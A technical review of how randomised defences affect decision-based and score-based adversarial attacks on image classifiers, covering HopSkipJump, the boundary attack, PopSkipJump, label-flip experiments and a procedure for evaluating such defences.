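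One of their checks is particularly unreliable for randomised defences. An attack without gradients should normally do worse than PGD, so if it does better, something is wrong with the gradients. But Carlini and colleagues warned in 2019 that randomised models were the most common cause of failure for the gradient-free attacks of the time. If such an attack does worse than PGD on a randomised defence, the random answers may have made it fail, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gradients are sound.

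## How wrong labels upset an ordinary decision-based attack

Most decision-based attacks start from an image that the classifier already mislabels, then move it towards the original while the label stays wrong. Every move depends on a label, and the attack normally queries each image only once. A few labels changed by the defence's randomness can therefore ruin the search without making the original image any safer.

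### Two attacks that rely on labels

Brendel and colleagues introduced the boundary attack, the first of this kind to work on ImageNet networks. An untargeted attack starts from an image of uniform random noise, and a targeted one from a photograph of the target class. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Move the current image a short way in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same, and then slightly closer to the original.
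2. Query the result.
3. If the label is still adversarial, keep the new image. Otherwise go back to the previous one.

The attack also uses labels to set its step sizes. Near a flat border, about half of the sideways moves should stay adversarial. If far fewer do, the attack shortens them. It shortens the moves towards the original in the same way, and stops when they are almost zero. Reaching that point took about 1.2 million queries per image on a 50-layer ImageNet network, although far fewer were enough to make the perturbation hard to see.

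The boundary attack learns little from the moves it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used them to work out which way the border faces. After 5,000 queries per ImageNet photograph, their attack had a median l2 perturbation of 2.3, compared with 32 for the boundary attack. Each round of HopSkipJump has three steps:

1. **Find the border.** Query the midpoint of the line between the adversarial image and the original. Keep the half that still has an adversarial label at one end and the original label at the other, and repeat until the interval is shorter than d^(−3/2) of the line, where d is the number of colour values.
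2. **Estimate its direction.** Add B small random vectors u₁, …, u_B of equal length to the border point and query each result. Average the vectors, counting each as positive if the label was adversarial and negative if it wasn't. The average points roughly straight into the adversarial region. B is 100 in the first round and grows with the square root of the round number.
3. **Step.** Move in that direction, halving the step until the label is adversarial, then start the next round.

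Maho, Furon and Le Merrer describe this loop in *SurFree* as the core of decision-based attacks. Their attack skips the second step and tries random directions instead. It still accepts a direction after a single adversarial label and then runs a binary search, so it also needs repeatable labels.

### One wrong answer in a halving search

If the original image is at 0 on the line, the adversarial image at 1 and the border at 0.8, the first query, at 0.5, should return the original label. If it returns a wrong one, the search discards everything above 0.5, including the border. Every remaining point belongs to the original class, so correct answers move the search back up to 0.5, where it stops. The attack now has an image that isn't adversarial but is closer to the original than any real adversarial example on that line.

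An error on the other side of the border does less harm. If the query at 0.875 wrongly returns the original label, the search ends just above 0.875, at an image that is adversarial but further from the original than it needs to be.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the search stops at 1/21,952 of the line, which takes 15 halvings. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Taking a vote of three at each point cuts the error rate per answer to 0.7% and the chance of a spoiled search to about 10%, but triples the queries. Larger images need more halvings:

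| Image | Halvings | 5% errors, one query | 5% errors, vote of three | 10% errors, one query | 10% errors, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 784 values | 15 | 54% | 10% | 79% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | 18 | 60% | 12% | 85% | 40% |
| ImageNet, 150,528 values | 26 | 74% | 17% | 94% | 52% |

These are upper bounds for random label flips. In an untargeted attack, any label except the original counts as adversarial, so a flip on the original side of the border always misleads the search. On the adversarial side, a flip picks one of nine other labels, and only one of them is the original class, so a query there misleads the search 0.56% of the time instead of 5%. If about half of the 15 queries fall on each side, the chance of a spoiled search is roughly 35%.

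Errors late in the search misplace the border by less, at most 1/1,024 of the line at the tenth halving, but even that is usually too much for the second step. The random vectors in that step are 1/784 as long as the line, and because their directions are random, they typically move the image only 1/21,952 of the line towards or away from the border. A point 1/1,024 of the line from the border is at about 21 times that distance, so the random points all land on the same side and their labels contain no information about direction. Only errors in the last two or three halvings are fairly harmless.

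### Errors in the other two steps

Once the search has found the border, the direction estimate tolerates flipped labels quite well. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues derive an approximation for the average cosine between the estimated and the true direction after n queries:

1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(n c²)),

where c measures how closely the labels follow the random vectors' movement across the border. For a deterministic classifier, c is about 0.8 at the border. If 5% of the answers on each side are wrong, c falls by a tenth. With 784 pixels and 100 queries, the cosine then drops from 0.27 to 0.25, and 23% more queries restore it.

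Gaussian noise on the image does far more damage here, because it makes the label probabilities change more gradually across the border. If the line has length 2 and σ = 0.25, the random points lie about 0.0001 on either side of the border. The chance of an adversarial label there is 50.01% or 49.99%, so a hundred such labels are practically coin tosses.

The third step assumes that the current image is adversarial and will stay so if the step is small enough. If an earlier error has left the image well inside the original class, no small step will produce a truly adversarial image. The attack keeps halving the step until a wrong label ends the loop, which takes 20 queries on average at a 5% error rate. By then the step is so small that the image hardly moves. The next binary search therefore runs between two images of the original class. Correct labels leave the current image where it is,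 but a wrong label moves it closer to the original, which shrinks the recorded perturbation and makes the attack seem to be progressing.

Attacks that compare whole directions can get stuck in a similar way. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) analyses attacks that remember the shortest distance found so far and reject any new direction that isn't adversarial at that distance. One false acceptance can make the recorded distance too short, and the attack then rejects every real improvement because none of them is adversarial at that distance. The paper's approximation also shows that noise misleads the attack most when a new direction is only slightly better or worse than the current one. To avoid counting chance mislabellings as successes, the paper calls an image adversarial only if the classifier's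 average output is wrong.

### Why the boundary attack fares worse

HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate directions, where one wrong label in a hundred matters little. A wrong label can disrupt the attack only on about 15 other queries per round, plus the few that test the step, and the attack may make progress for several rounds before that happens. In the boundary attack, a wrong label on any candidate can spoil the current image, and each successful candidate moves that image only slightly.

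If half of the candidates land in the original class and 5% of those get a wrong label, the attack accepts a false candidate about once every 40 queries and never rechecks it. The attack may recover from one such error, because a later candidate can cross back over the border. After a few errors, though, hardly any nearby candidates are adversarial, so the attack shortens its steps. This makes crossing back even less likely, and the attack probably ends up stuck inside the original class.

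Voting doesn't easily fix this, because the attack tests so many candidates. If 5% of labels flipped, the attack would make about 690 false acceptances over 27,560 candidates. Taking a majority vote of three queries per candidate would still leave about 100. A vote of 13 would reduce the chance of even one false acceptance to about 1.4%, but the attack would then need about 358,000 queries.

### The label-flip experiment

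Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested these attacks on a small network and 500 MNIST images, replacing the network's label with a different, random one on 0%, 5% or 10% of queries. They measured the median border distance, which is the distance from the original image to the real border in the direction the attack found. An attack therefore can't improve its result by returning a nearby image that isn't adversarial. The comparison included their own attack, PopSkipJump, which is designed for random labels.

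| Attack | No flips | 5% flips | 10% flips | Median queries at 0%, 5% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.61 | 2.16 (3.5 times) | 3.67 (6.0 times) | 12,844; 13,333; 13,108 |
| HopSkipJump, vote of three | 0.59 | 0.75 (1.3 times) | 1.32 (2.2 times) | 38,532; 42,009; 40,813 |
| Boundary attack | 0.46 | 15.58 (34 times) | 15.84 (34 times) | 27,560; 27,561; 27,551 |
| Boundary attack, vote of three | 0.49 | 15.60 (32 times) | 15.90 (32 times) | 82,665; 82,716; 82,677 |
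| PopSkipJump | 0.60 | 0.63 (1.05 times) | 0.65 (1.08 times) | 14,270; 17,856; 17,931 |

The ratios are safer to use than the distances, which come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives values 100 times smaller for the same experiment, and the rescaling it describes (dividing by √d, about 28 here) doesn't explain the difference. If the appendix uses ordinary l2 distances, 15.6 is roughly the distance between a digit and an image of pure random noise, so the boundary attack had achieved almost nothing.

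The boundary attack found the smallest perturbations when no labels were flipped but by far the largest when some were, so an attack's record against deterministic networks is a poor guide to how it will perform when labels can flip. The query counts of the ordinary attacks hardly changed, so an evaluator who looked only at those would think the run was normal.

A real defence can disrupt these attacks more than flipping 5% of labels does, because its wrong labels are concentrated on the inputs the attacks query. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to CIFAR-10 images. The noise changed the label on 2.1% of queries at clean images but on 19% of HopSkipJump's queries.

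Voting over a fixed number of repetitions works poorly when error rates are this uneven. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives a bound in which the number of repetitions needed grows as 1/(½ − e)², where e is the error rate per answer. A search point with a 45% error rate therefore needs 81 times as many repetitions as one with 5%.

### A failed attack is a fault in the test

The label-flip experiment used the same network throughout. Random flips don't move the borders of the majority classifier, so every adversarial example that existed without flips still existed with them. PopSkipJump needed about a quarter more queries to find directions almost as good as those it found without flips. The sixfold rise in HopSkipJump's border distance therefore came from damage to the attack. An evaluator who ran only HopSkipJump could mistake the random label errors for a strong defence.

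Chen and colleagues ran into this problem in 2019 when they attacked region-based classification, a defence that labels random points in a small cube around the image and takes a vote. HopSkipJump became unstable because its search had trouble locating the border, so they stopped the search earlier, at 1/100 of the line, which takes seven halvings. With 2,000 queries per MNIST image, the attack then succeeded 82% of the time within an l-infinity limit of 0.3 and 93% within an l2 limit of 3. They concluded that random gradients don't stop their attack. That was reasonable for a voted classifier, whose labels are almost deterministic away from the border, but the label-flip experiment shows that it doesn't extend to labels from single draws.

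Some tests of defences have made the mistake anyway. Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise to the network's scores only when the highest score is low, as it tends to be near a border. They ran several decision-based attacks with the original code and default settings, and reported that success on ImageNet generally fell to 0%. These were targeted attacks, and success meant that the final image got the target label, however large the perturbation. An attack that simply returned its starting photograph of the target class would nearly always pass that test, since the defence leaves confident predictions alone. A score of 0% means that the attacks did worse than if they had never moved. (Aithal and Li also report a measure that limits the perturbation size.)

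Carlini and colleagues consider attacks with default settings an insufficient test of a defence. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test for identifying attacks that are too weak. The test alters the defended classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the allowed perturbation size, then checks whether the attack finds it. One defence in the paper had 32% accuracy under the original attack, 8% under a better one and 0.7% under the strongest.

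For randomised defences, the evaluator can also do a check that takes less work, by running the attack on the undefended base classifier while flipping 5% of its labels at random. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defence is no evidence that the defence works.

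## Testing with a decision-based attack that expects random labels

PopSkipJump is a decision-based attack built for random labels, and designers can run it on their own classifiers to find adversarial examples that ordinary attacks miss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues based it on HopSkipJump. It keeps the same three steps in each round (find the border, estimate its direction, move) but collects enough labels at each step that one wrong label has little effect. Because it needs only labels, the same program can test Gaussian noise, dropout, random cropping or a mixture of them.

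### Finding the border when labels contradict each other

HopSkipJump halves an interval and never returns to the half it discards. PopSkipJump discards nothing. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows the S-shaped curve described earlier, with a centre z, a slope s and a flip rate e. The line runs from the adversarial image at position 0 to the original at position 1. The search starts with a grid of possible values for the three numbers, all equally likely, and repeats two steps:

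1. Calculate, for each position on the line, how much a label there should reveal about z, s and e, and query the most informative position.
2. Multiply the probability of each combination on the grid by the probability it gave to the label that came back, then rescale so that the total is 1. (This is Bayes' rule.)

Suppose the border is sharp, 5% of labels flip, and the border can only be at 0.3 or 0.7. A query at 0.5 returns the original label with probability 0.95 if the border is at 0.3, and 0.05 if it is at 0.7. One such label makes 0.3 nineteen times as likely as 0.7. If that label was flipped, the next query at 0.5 will probably return the other label and bring the odds back to even, whereas halving would have permanently discarded the half containing the border.

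If the labels never contradict each other, the most informative position to query is the middle of the remaining interval, so the search becomes an ordinary binary search. The attack therefore needs few extra queries on a nearly deterministic classifier.

The direction estimate needs more labels if the border point is badly placed, so the attack keeps searching for a better point as long as this reduces the total number of labels needed. About every ten queries, it recalculates how many labels the direction estimate will need. It stops searching when ten more queries have changed that number by ten or fewer.

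The published grid is coarse, with 101 positions for MNIST and 301 for CIFAR-10, 31 slopes from 10 to 1,000, and only two flip rates, printed as 0.9 and 1, which presumably means 10% and zero. It therefore doesn't cover a channel that flips 40% of labels, or Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 on a line of length 2, which has a slope of about 3.2. An evaluator should widen the grid to suit the defence, although this takes more computing time. Choosing one query with the published grid already means adding up about 630,000 terms for MNIST and 5.6 million for CIFAR-10.

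### How many labels a direction takes

PopSkipJump works out how accurate HopSkipJump's direction estimate would be on a deterministic classifier, then collects as many random labels as it takes to match it:

n = C²(d − 1) / (a²(1 − C²)).

Here n is the number of labels, d is the number of colour values in the image, and C is the target for the average cosine between the estimated and the true direction. The last symbol, a, measures how much each label reveals. To calculate it, take each random point's displacement towards the original class in standard deviations, multiply it by +1 if the label is the original one and by −1 if it isn't, and average over the points. (The cosine formula in the previous section called this quantity c.)

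For a deterministic classifier, a is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Flips alone multiply a by 1 − 2e, and therefore multiply n by 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.56 at e = 10% and 25 at e = 40%. In the label-flip experiment on MNIST, PopSkipJump used only about a quarter more queries at 10% flips. With ten classes, a flip on the adversarial side usually produces another wrong label, which still counts as adversarial, and this lowers the expected factor from 1.56 to 1.27. At 5% flips the expected factor is 1.12, but queries again rose by a quarter, perhaps because the grid has no flip rate between zero and 10%.

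A shallow slope costs far more. Let β be the standard deviation of the random points in any one direction, as a fraction of the line. If the label probabilities change little across the cloud of points, a is approximately

a ≈ 2sβ(1 − 2e),

so n grows with the inverse square of both the slope and the width of the cloud. HopSkipJump's cloud is extremely narrow, which does no harm if the border is sharp. PopSkipJump places its points about 220 times further out on MNIST, at 0.28 of the line's length instead of 1/784. The table shows how many times more labels a direction takes than on a deterministic classifier. The noise levels in brackets are for a line of length 2.

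| Labels near the border | HopSkipJump's narrow cloud | PopSkipJump's wide cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp border, 10% flips | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Sharp border, 40% flips | 25 | 25 |
| Slope 100 (σ = 0.008) | 7,700 | 1.1 |
| Slope 10 (σ = 0.08) | 770,000 | 16 |
| Slope 3.2 (σ = 0.25) | 7.5 million | 155 |

The cloud can't be arbitrarily wide, because real borders curve. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tried a range of widths on deterministic networks and chose one of the largest that didn't noticeably change the results.

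Anyone who writes their own version should correct a formula in the paper. For a sharp border, equation 6 gives the effect of centring the cloud at a distance Δ from the border. As printed, it multiplies Δ by β, but the proof in the appendix implies that it should divide:

a = (1 − 2e) × √(2/π) × exp(−(Δ/β)²/2).

With the corrected formula, the attack needs 2.7 times as many labels when a border point is off by one standard deviation of the cloud, and 55 times as many when it is off by two. With the printed version and β = 0.01, the same errors appear to require no extra labels, so the search would stop much too early. Equation 5, which covers finite slopes, divides by β correctly.

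The sample-size formula may matter less than its prominence in the paper suggests. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gave HopSkipJump up to five times its usual number of points per round on deterministic networks, the results for a given total number of queries hardly changed. They concluded that the formulas are "not essential" to the attack's success. But five is small compared with the factor of 155 in the table, so an evaluator testing strong noise should still use the formula.

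The third step is simpler than in HopSkipJump. PopSkipJump moves the full distance without checking that the new image is still adversarial, because a reliable check would require many labels. It then extends the line by half its length beyond the new image, so the next search is more likely to have points on both sides of the border.

### Border distance as the measure

Measuring the result of an attack on a probabilistic classifier requires a metric that random errors don't distort. Accuracy under attack is unsuitable for comparing noise levels, because different levels cause different numbers of errors on clean images. Defences built on the same network therefore get different scores even with a perturbation limit of zero.

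Simon-Gabriel and colleagues instead use the border distance, which is the distance to the point in the attack's direction where the true and adversarial classes are equally likely. Two attacks in the same direction get the same score even if one stops slightly short of the border and the other slightly beyond it. They located this point using the true label probabilities, which an attacker doesn't have. A designer can estimate the point's location by counting labels along the line.

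Border distance does not measure how often a perturbation works. A defence that makes labels very random can have the same border distance as its base classifier even though every adversarial example near the border is unreliable.

### The experiments on four kinds of randomness

The main experiments used one small network for MNIST and one 121-layer network for CIFAR-10, with 500 test images each. The team randomised each network's labels at several strengths by sampling the label from the network's scores, applying dropout, adding Gaussian noise to the image, or randomly cropping and resizing it. They didn't test random compression. They kept only images that the classifier labelled correctly at least 75% of the time when it randomly cropped them to 22 pixels a side, so the results give little evidence about images with very unstable labels.

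After 32 rounds, PopSkipJump's median border distance was nearly the same for every kind and strength of randomness, and about the same as the distance HopSkipJump reached on the network without randomness. HopSkipJump failed at low noise levels.

Sampling from the scores can't move the border, because dividing every score by the same temperature leaves their order unchanged. That experiment therefore tested only whether the attack could find the border. Gaussian noise, dropout and cropping could have moved the border, so their results are evidence that these defences didn't push it away from the images.

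### Against repeated queries, and against gradients

The obvious alternative to PopSkipJump is to run HopSkipJump and take a vote over r queries at every point. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested this with labels sampled from the classifier's scores, increasing r until the voting version matched PopSkipJump's border distance. Voting needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump, even when the labels were almost deterministic. Much of the difference came from HopSkipJump's narrow cloud of points. With the wider cloud, voting did much better, but PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries.

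Voting wastes labels in the direction step. If each label is only slightly better than a coin toss, a vote of three at one point gives only as much information as 2.25 labels at different points. When labels are already reliable, the two extra queries add almost nothing. PopSkipJump spreads its extra labels over new points and collects them only when the search has detected noise in the labels.

In a smaller comparison, on 100 MNIST and 50 CIFAR-10 images, PopSkipJump did about as well as three white-box attacks: PGD with 50 steps and an l2 limit, a gradient attack that Brendel and others published in 2019, and a version of PopSkipJump that used true gradients instead of estimates. All three white-box attacks had exact gradients and faced no noise.

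This is impressive for an attack that sees only labels, but the comparison again randomised labels only by sampling them from the network's scores. The white-box attacks therefore faced an ordinary network's border, so the comparison doesn't show how PopSkipJump would rank against a good gradient attack when the defence is dropout or Gaussian noise.

### The price in queries

At high noise levels, PopSkipJump could need a million queries per image. The formula gives a similar number. Over 32 rounds, the direction estimates need about 12,300 labels for a deterministic classifier, and would need 1.9 million if the slope were 3.2 throughout.

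Under Gaussian noise, the attack also needs more labels per direction as it makes progress. The slope, measured in fractions of the line, is proportional to the line's length, so halving the distance to the original image quadruples the number of labels per direction. An attacker who accepts a large perturbation therefore needs far fewer labels than one who wants the smallest possible.

The attack needs fewer labels when the defence takes a vote over several random draws, because the defence then does averaging that the attacker would otherwise have to do. Near the border, a vote over 25 draws makes the curve about four times as steep, so estimating a direction takes about one sixteenth as many labels. At a slope of 3.2 and with the wide cloud, the factor drops from 155 to about 10.

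For an evaluator, computing time matters more than the number of queries. An attack took up to a minute per MNIST image and a few minutes per CIFAR-10 image on a graphics card from 2016. Direction estimates use at least a hundred times as many labels as the searches but take roughly the same time, because they can run in large batches. The searches must make their queries one at a time, with a calculation between queries.

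Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used 20 images to test two ways to speed up the searches. One makes five queries after each calculation, and the other narrows the grid around the values found in the previous round. Both saved time without making the results noticeably worse.

### What "almost no extra robustness" covers

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the randomised defences they tested "offer almost no extra robustness to decision-based attacks". Their experiments support this if robustness is measured by an image's distance to the decision border. Adversarial examples were about as close to the original images with the defence as without it, and an attacker with enough queries could find them.

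The conclusion covers only single draws from networks that the team had added randomness to. It doesn't contradict the certificates for randomized smoothing, which cover voted labels, usually from networks trained on noisy images. A certificate gives a lower limit on an image's distance to the majority classifier's border, and PopSkipJump gives an upper limit. If the measured distance is smaller than the certified radius, the most likely explanation is a bug in one of the two programs.

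A point on the border also fools a single-draw classifier only about half the time. For an image 0.5 from a flat border, a perturbation just over 0.5 works on every query without noise, but on only about 50% of queries under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25. With the same noise, a perturbation of 0.75 works on 84% of queries, and one of 1.0, which reaches 2σ past the border, works on 97.7%. The noise has therefore doubled the perturbation that a reliable attack needs.

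An attacker who can submit the image repeatedly may accept a 50% chance of fooling the classifier, but one with a single attempt has to move the image further past the border. The extra distance is smaller if the system takes a vote over several random draws. With 25 draws, an image only 0.1 past the border fools the classifier about 95% of the time.

The increase in queries also protects the classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that whether such attacks are feasible depends greatly on the noise level, because PopSkipJump can need orders of magnitude more queries on a noisy classifier than on a deterministic one. Their conclusion about robustness therefore assumes that the attacker can make that many queries.

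### Later tests, 2023 to 2026

The most direct later test comes from Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*. They ran PopSkipJump against classifiers with Gaussian noise, on 100 images from each of three datasets. (CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.) The attack had to stay within an l2 size of 3 and 20,000 queries on the CIFAR images, and within 21 and 40,000 queries on ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack:

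| Noise σ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95%, 47% | 60%, 15% | 81%, 97% |
| 0.02 | 94%, 53% | 58%, 26% | 80%, 97% |
| 0.05 | 82%, 71% | 46%, 46% | 76%, 91% |
| 0.07 | 65%, 60% | 37%, 37% | 74%, 85% |
| 0.1 | 36%, 33% | 27%, 37% | 68%, 79% |

Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy because the undefended network had labelled all 100 images correctly, while clean accuracy covers the whole test set.

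Noise of 0.05 appears to protect another 24 CIFAR-10 images in every 100, but this may not contradict the 2021 conclusion, because the attack was already doing badly without noise. At an l2 limit of 3, it left 47% of images correctly labelled on an undefended network, although ordinary networks often score close to 0% at a limit of 0.5. A second run on the same undefended network, for a comparison with random cropping, left 41%.

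Even an attack that works correctly could produce a rise like this. If it returns images at the border, each of its 53 successes would fool the classifier only about half the time. That alone would raise accuracy under attack from 47% to about 74%. The query limit would also matter, since by the formula the attack needs about 25 times as many labels per direction at σ = 0.05 and a distance of 3 as it does without noise.

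Random cropping gave little protection in the same test. Cropping CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 29 pixels a side left 37% correctly classified under attack, and cropping to 25 pixels left 33%, compared with 41% without cropping. Two defences that train a network with noise in its layers scored 98% and 20%. Neither figure is strong evidence of how well those defences work, because the attack had trouble with an undefended network.

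Zimmer and colleagues propose adding noise only when the classifier's confidence is low, which tends to happen near a border. With σ = 0.05 and a confidence threshold of 0.8, clean accuracy stayed at 94% and accuracy under attack was 59%. The standard error with 100 images is about 5 percentage points, so the improvement over 47% is suggestive at best.

The ImageNet results don't show whether noise helps, because the attack failed on 97% of images even with no defence. HopSkipJump had reached a median perturbation of 2.3 on ImageNet with 5,000 queries, so a perturbation limit of 21 and 40,000 queries should have been ample. One possible cause is the width of the cloud of random points. The rule in the PopSkipJump paper sets the cloud's radius at √d/100 times the distance from the border point to the original image, a factor of 0.28 for an MNIST digit but 3.9 for a 224 × 224 photograph. An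 evaluator who uses PopSkipJump on large images has to choose a smaller radius by testing it on the undefended network.

As noise increases, accuracy falls from 97% to 79%. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this to noise changing labels more easily when there are many classes. A changed label counts as a success for an untargeted attacker, so the fall isn't evidence of a better attack either.

*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a useful test on ImageNet. Its label-only attack is designed for random labels and searches for a whole region of images that the classifier mislabels with at least a chosen probability. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.02 and at most 1,000 queries, the classifier's accuracy was about 56% under HopSkipJump and below 2% under the new attack. The same noise had reduced the average success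 of existing attacks from 69% to 25%.

This is good evidence that weak noise doesn't stop a label-only attacker who plans for it, at least if large perturbations are acceptable. The perturbations had an average l2 size of about 14, equivalent to changing every colour value by 9 of 255 levels. The experiment doesn't show whether the noise moved the border, because Hong and colleagues didn't compare the smallest perturbations with and without it. They also tested only one noise level, which was low.

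Other tests used attacks that rely on repeatable labels. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues ran SignFlip, which shrinks a perturbation while flipping the signs of randomly chosen values. Input noise raised accuracy under this attack from 6% to 86% on one network and from 21% to 86% on another, and lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. They tested averaging over repeated queries only with score-based attacks, so the SignFlip figures may mainly reflect the noise disrupting the attack.

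*BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, compares label-only attacks on defended ImageNet networks. Some attacks often failed on every image, others succeeded about 40% of the time, and SignFlip and RayS, which both work by flipping signs, succeeded more than 70% of the time. The benchmark groups defences by whether they are applied in training or at inference, so its results don't isolate the effect of random labels.

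Recent work has mostly turned to other targets. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves on RayS and concentrates on small query budgets. It lists as targets standard and adversarially trained networks, commercial services, and a detector that looks for suspiciously similar queries. The defences published in 2026 by Dashtbani and colleagues and by Javeri and colleagues are meant to stop score-based attackers.

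None of these tests establishes whether randomised defences add robustness on large images, and results from small images may not apply to large ones. For example, Aithal and Li found that the boundary attack and HopSkipJump did comparatively better against their defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than on larger images.

### Running the test on one's own classifier

The published results suggest the following procedure:

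1. Switch the randomness off and run HopSkipJump and PopSkipJump for the same number of rounds. Their border distances should be similar to each other and to those from a gradient attack. If PopSkipJump does worse, adjust the radius and the grid before going on.
2. Switch the defence on and repeat the attack for the same number of rounds, without a limit on queries. Record how many it uses.
3. For each image, count labels along the line through the attack's result to find where the two classes are equally likely, and measure the border distance there.
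4. Submit images at and beyond the border to the complete system, with its real voting rule, to find how large a perturbation must be to succeed at the rate that matters.
5. If the border distance is larger than it was without the defence, double the number of labels per direction and then the number of rounds. An increase that disappears came from an unfinished attack. One that remains may mean that the defence has moved the border, and a gradient attack on the same classifier can check this.

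## Judging small noise as protection when queries are limited

Defenders also make the more modest claim that randomness can protect a classifier by raising the number of queries an attack needs beyond the attacker's limit. The noise can be very weak for this purpose. Typical values of σ are 0.01 and 0.02, or about 2.5 and 5 of the 255 brightness levels, which is less than a tenth of the usual noise for certificates.

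### Noise size against step size

A score-based attacker compares the answers at x and x + μu, a step of size μ in a random Gaussian direction. Suppose the margin changes linearly near x, with a gradient of length G. The step then typically changes the margin by μG. The defence's noise shifts each answer by about σG, and so the difference between two answers by √2σG. G cancels, and the ratio of noise to signal is

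√2 × σ/μ.

Byun and colleagues found that the margin on clean CIFAR-10 images had an average standard deviation of 0.04 at σ = 0.01. The difference between two answers therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.057, while a step of μ = 0.001 changes the true margin by only about 0.004.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a bound on the number of queries that depends on the same ratio σ/μ. Relative to no noise, it grows as (1 + √2σ/μ)². The other columns below follow from the linear approximation:

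| σ/μ | Chance that one comparison points the wrong way | Repeats of the pair that shrink the noise to the size of the signal | Growth of the query bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% | 1 | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 30% | 2 | 6 times |
| 5 | 45% | 50 | 65 times |
| 20 | 49% | 800 | 860 times |

This is an upper bound on the number of queries the attack could need. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense* that a defender wants a lower bound.

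The attacker also chooses the step size, μ. With σ and μ both at 0.01, Qin and colleagues found that NES, a standard gradient-estimating attack, almost never failed on CIFAR-10. They criticise earlier work, including that of Byun and colleagues, for overlooking the attacker's choice of μ. But larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate from about 5% to 23% for NES and 26% for Bandit, a related attack.

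### Random Noise Defense under attackers who average

Qin and colleagues tested single-draw classifiers, mainly against score-based attacks, with an l-infinity limit of 0.05 (13 brightness levels) and 10,000 queries per image. Noise with σ = 0.02 reduced accuracy from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet.

The table compares success rates at σ = 0.02 with and without averaging over repeated queries. The total stays at 10,000 queries:

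| Attack | CIFAR-10, one answer per point | CIFAR-10, ten averaged | ImageNet, one answer per point | ImageNet, ten averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 52% | 56% | 24% | 22% |
| Bandit | 30% | 46% | 40% | 51% |
| SignHunter | 63% | 81% | 47% | 57% |
| Square | 70% | 88% | 65% | 83% |

Square changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if the margin falls, so one misleading comparison can make it keep a bad change or reject a good one. NES already averages over many directions, so repeating a query mostly wastes a query that could have been used to test a new direction.

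The gradient-estimating attacks in this table used a step of 0.001, a twentieth of the noise, which is a poor choice for an attacker who knows the defence. In a later comparison, Qin and colleagues tuned both the step and the number of repeats for each attack. NES then succeeded on 95% of CIFAR-10 images and 76% of ImageNet images, although part of the change may come from the different networks. Square succeeded on 88% of CIFAR-10 images and 90% of ImageNet images.

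They also fine-tuned the networks on noisy images so that they could raise σ to 0.05. On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of NES to 48% and that of Square to 62%, with accuracy at 92.4%. On ImageNet, Square still succeeded 85% of the time, and accuracy fell by nearly 4 points. Noise worked better on top of adversarial training. On ImageNet, it lowered Square's success rate from 84% to 61% and reduced accuracy by another 3.5 points.

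The number of queries needed limits averaging. An attacker who could repeat each query infinitely many times would see the exact average score, which is a deterministic function no steeper than the original one. Qin and colleagues argue that averaging would still be limited in this case, because their bound keeps a term in σ⁴/μ², but that term comes from the bound being loose.

### Small noise against labels and against scores

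Byun and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker. At σ = 0.01, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 75.5% on ImageNet. These are the success rates on 250 ImageNet photographs, with an l2 limit of 5 and 20,000 queries:

| Attack | Sees | No noise | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
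| GeoDA | Labels | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| SimBA | Scores | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | Scores | 95.2% | 68.4% | 10.4% |
| Bandit | Scores | 98.4% | 8.4% | 16.4% |

Noise of 0.001 is a quarter of one brightness level, slightly less than the rounding error from saving an image in 8-bit format. If that is enough to stop Sign-OPT and GeoDA, the attacks were extremely fragile. More noise didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, doubling σ to 0.02 lowered accuracy by another 3 points and raised HopSkipJump's success rate from 23% to 30%, probably because random misclassifications counted as successes.

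Byun and colleagues also gave HopSkipJump a vote over repeated queries. They concluded that voting does worse for the same number of queries, but their own figures for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.01 show this only for small totals:

| Total queries per image | One query per point | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (vote of 5) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (vote of 5) |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (vote of 10) |
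| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (vote of 20) |

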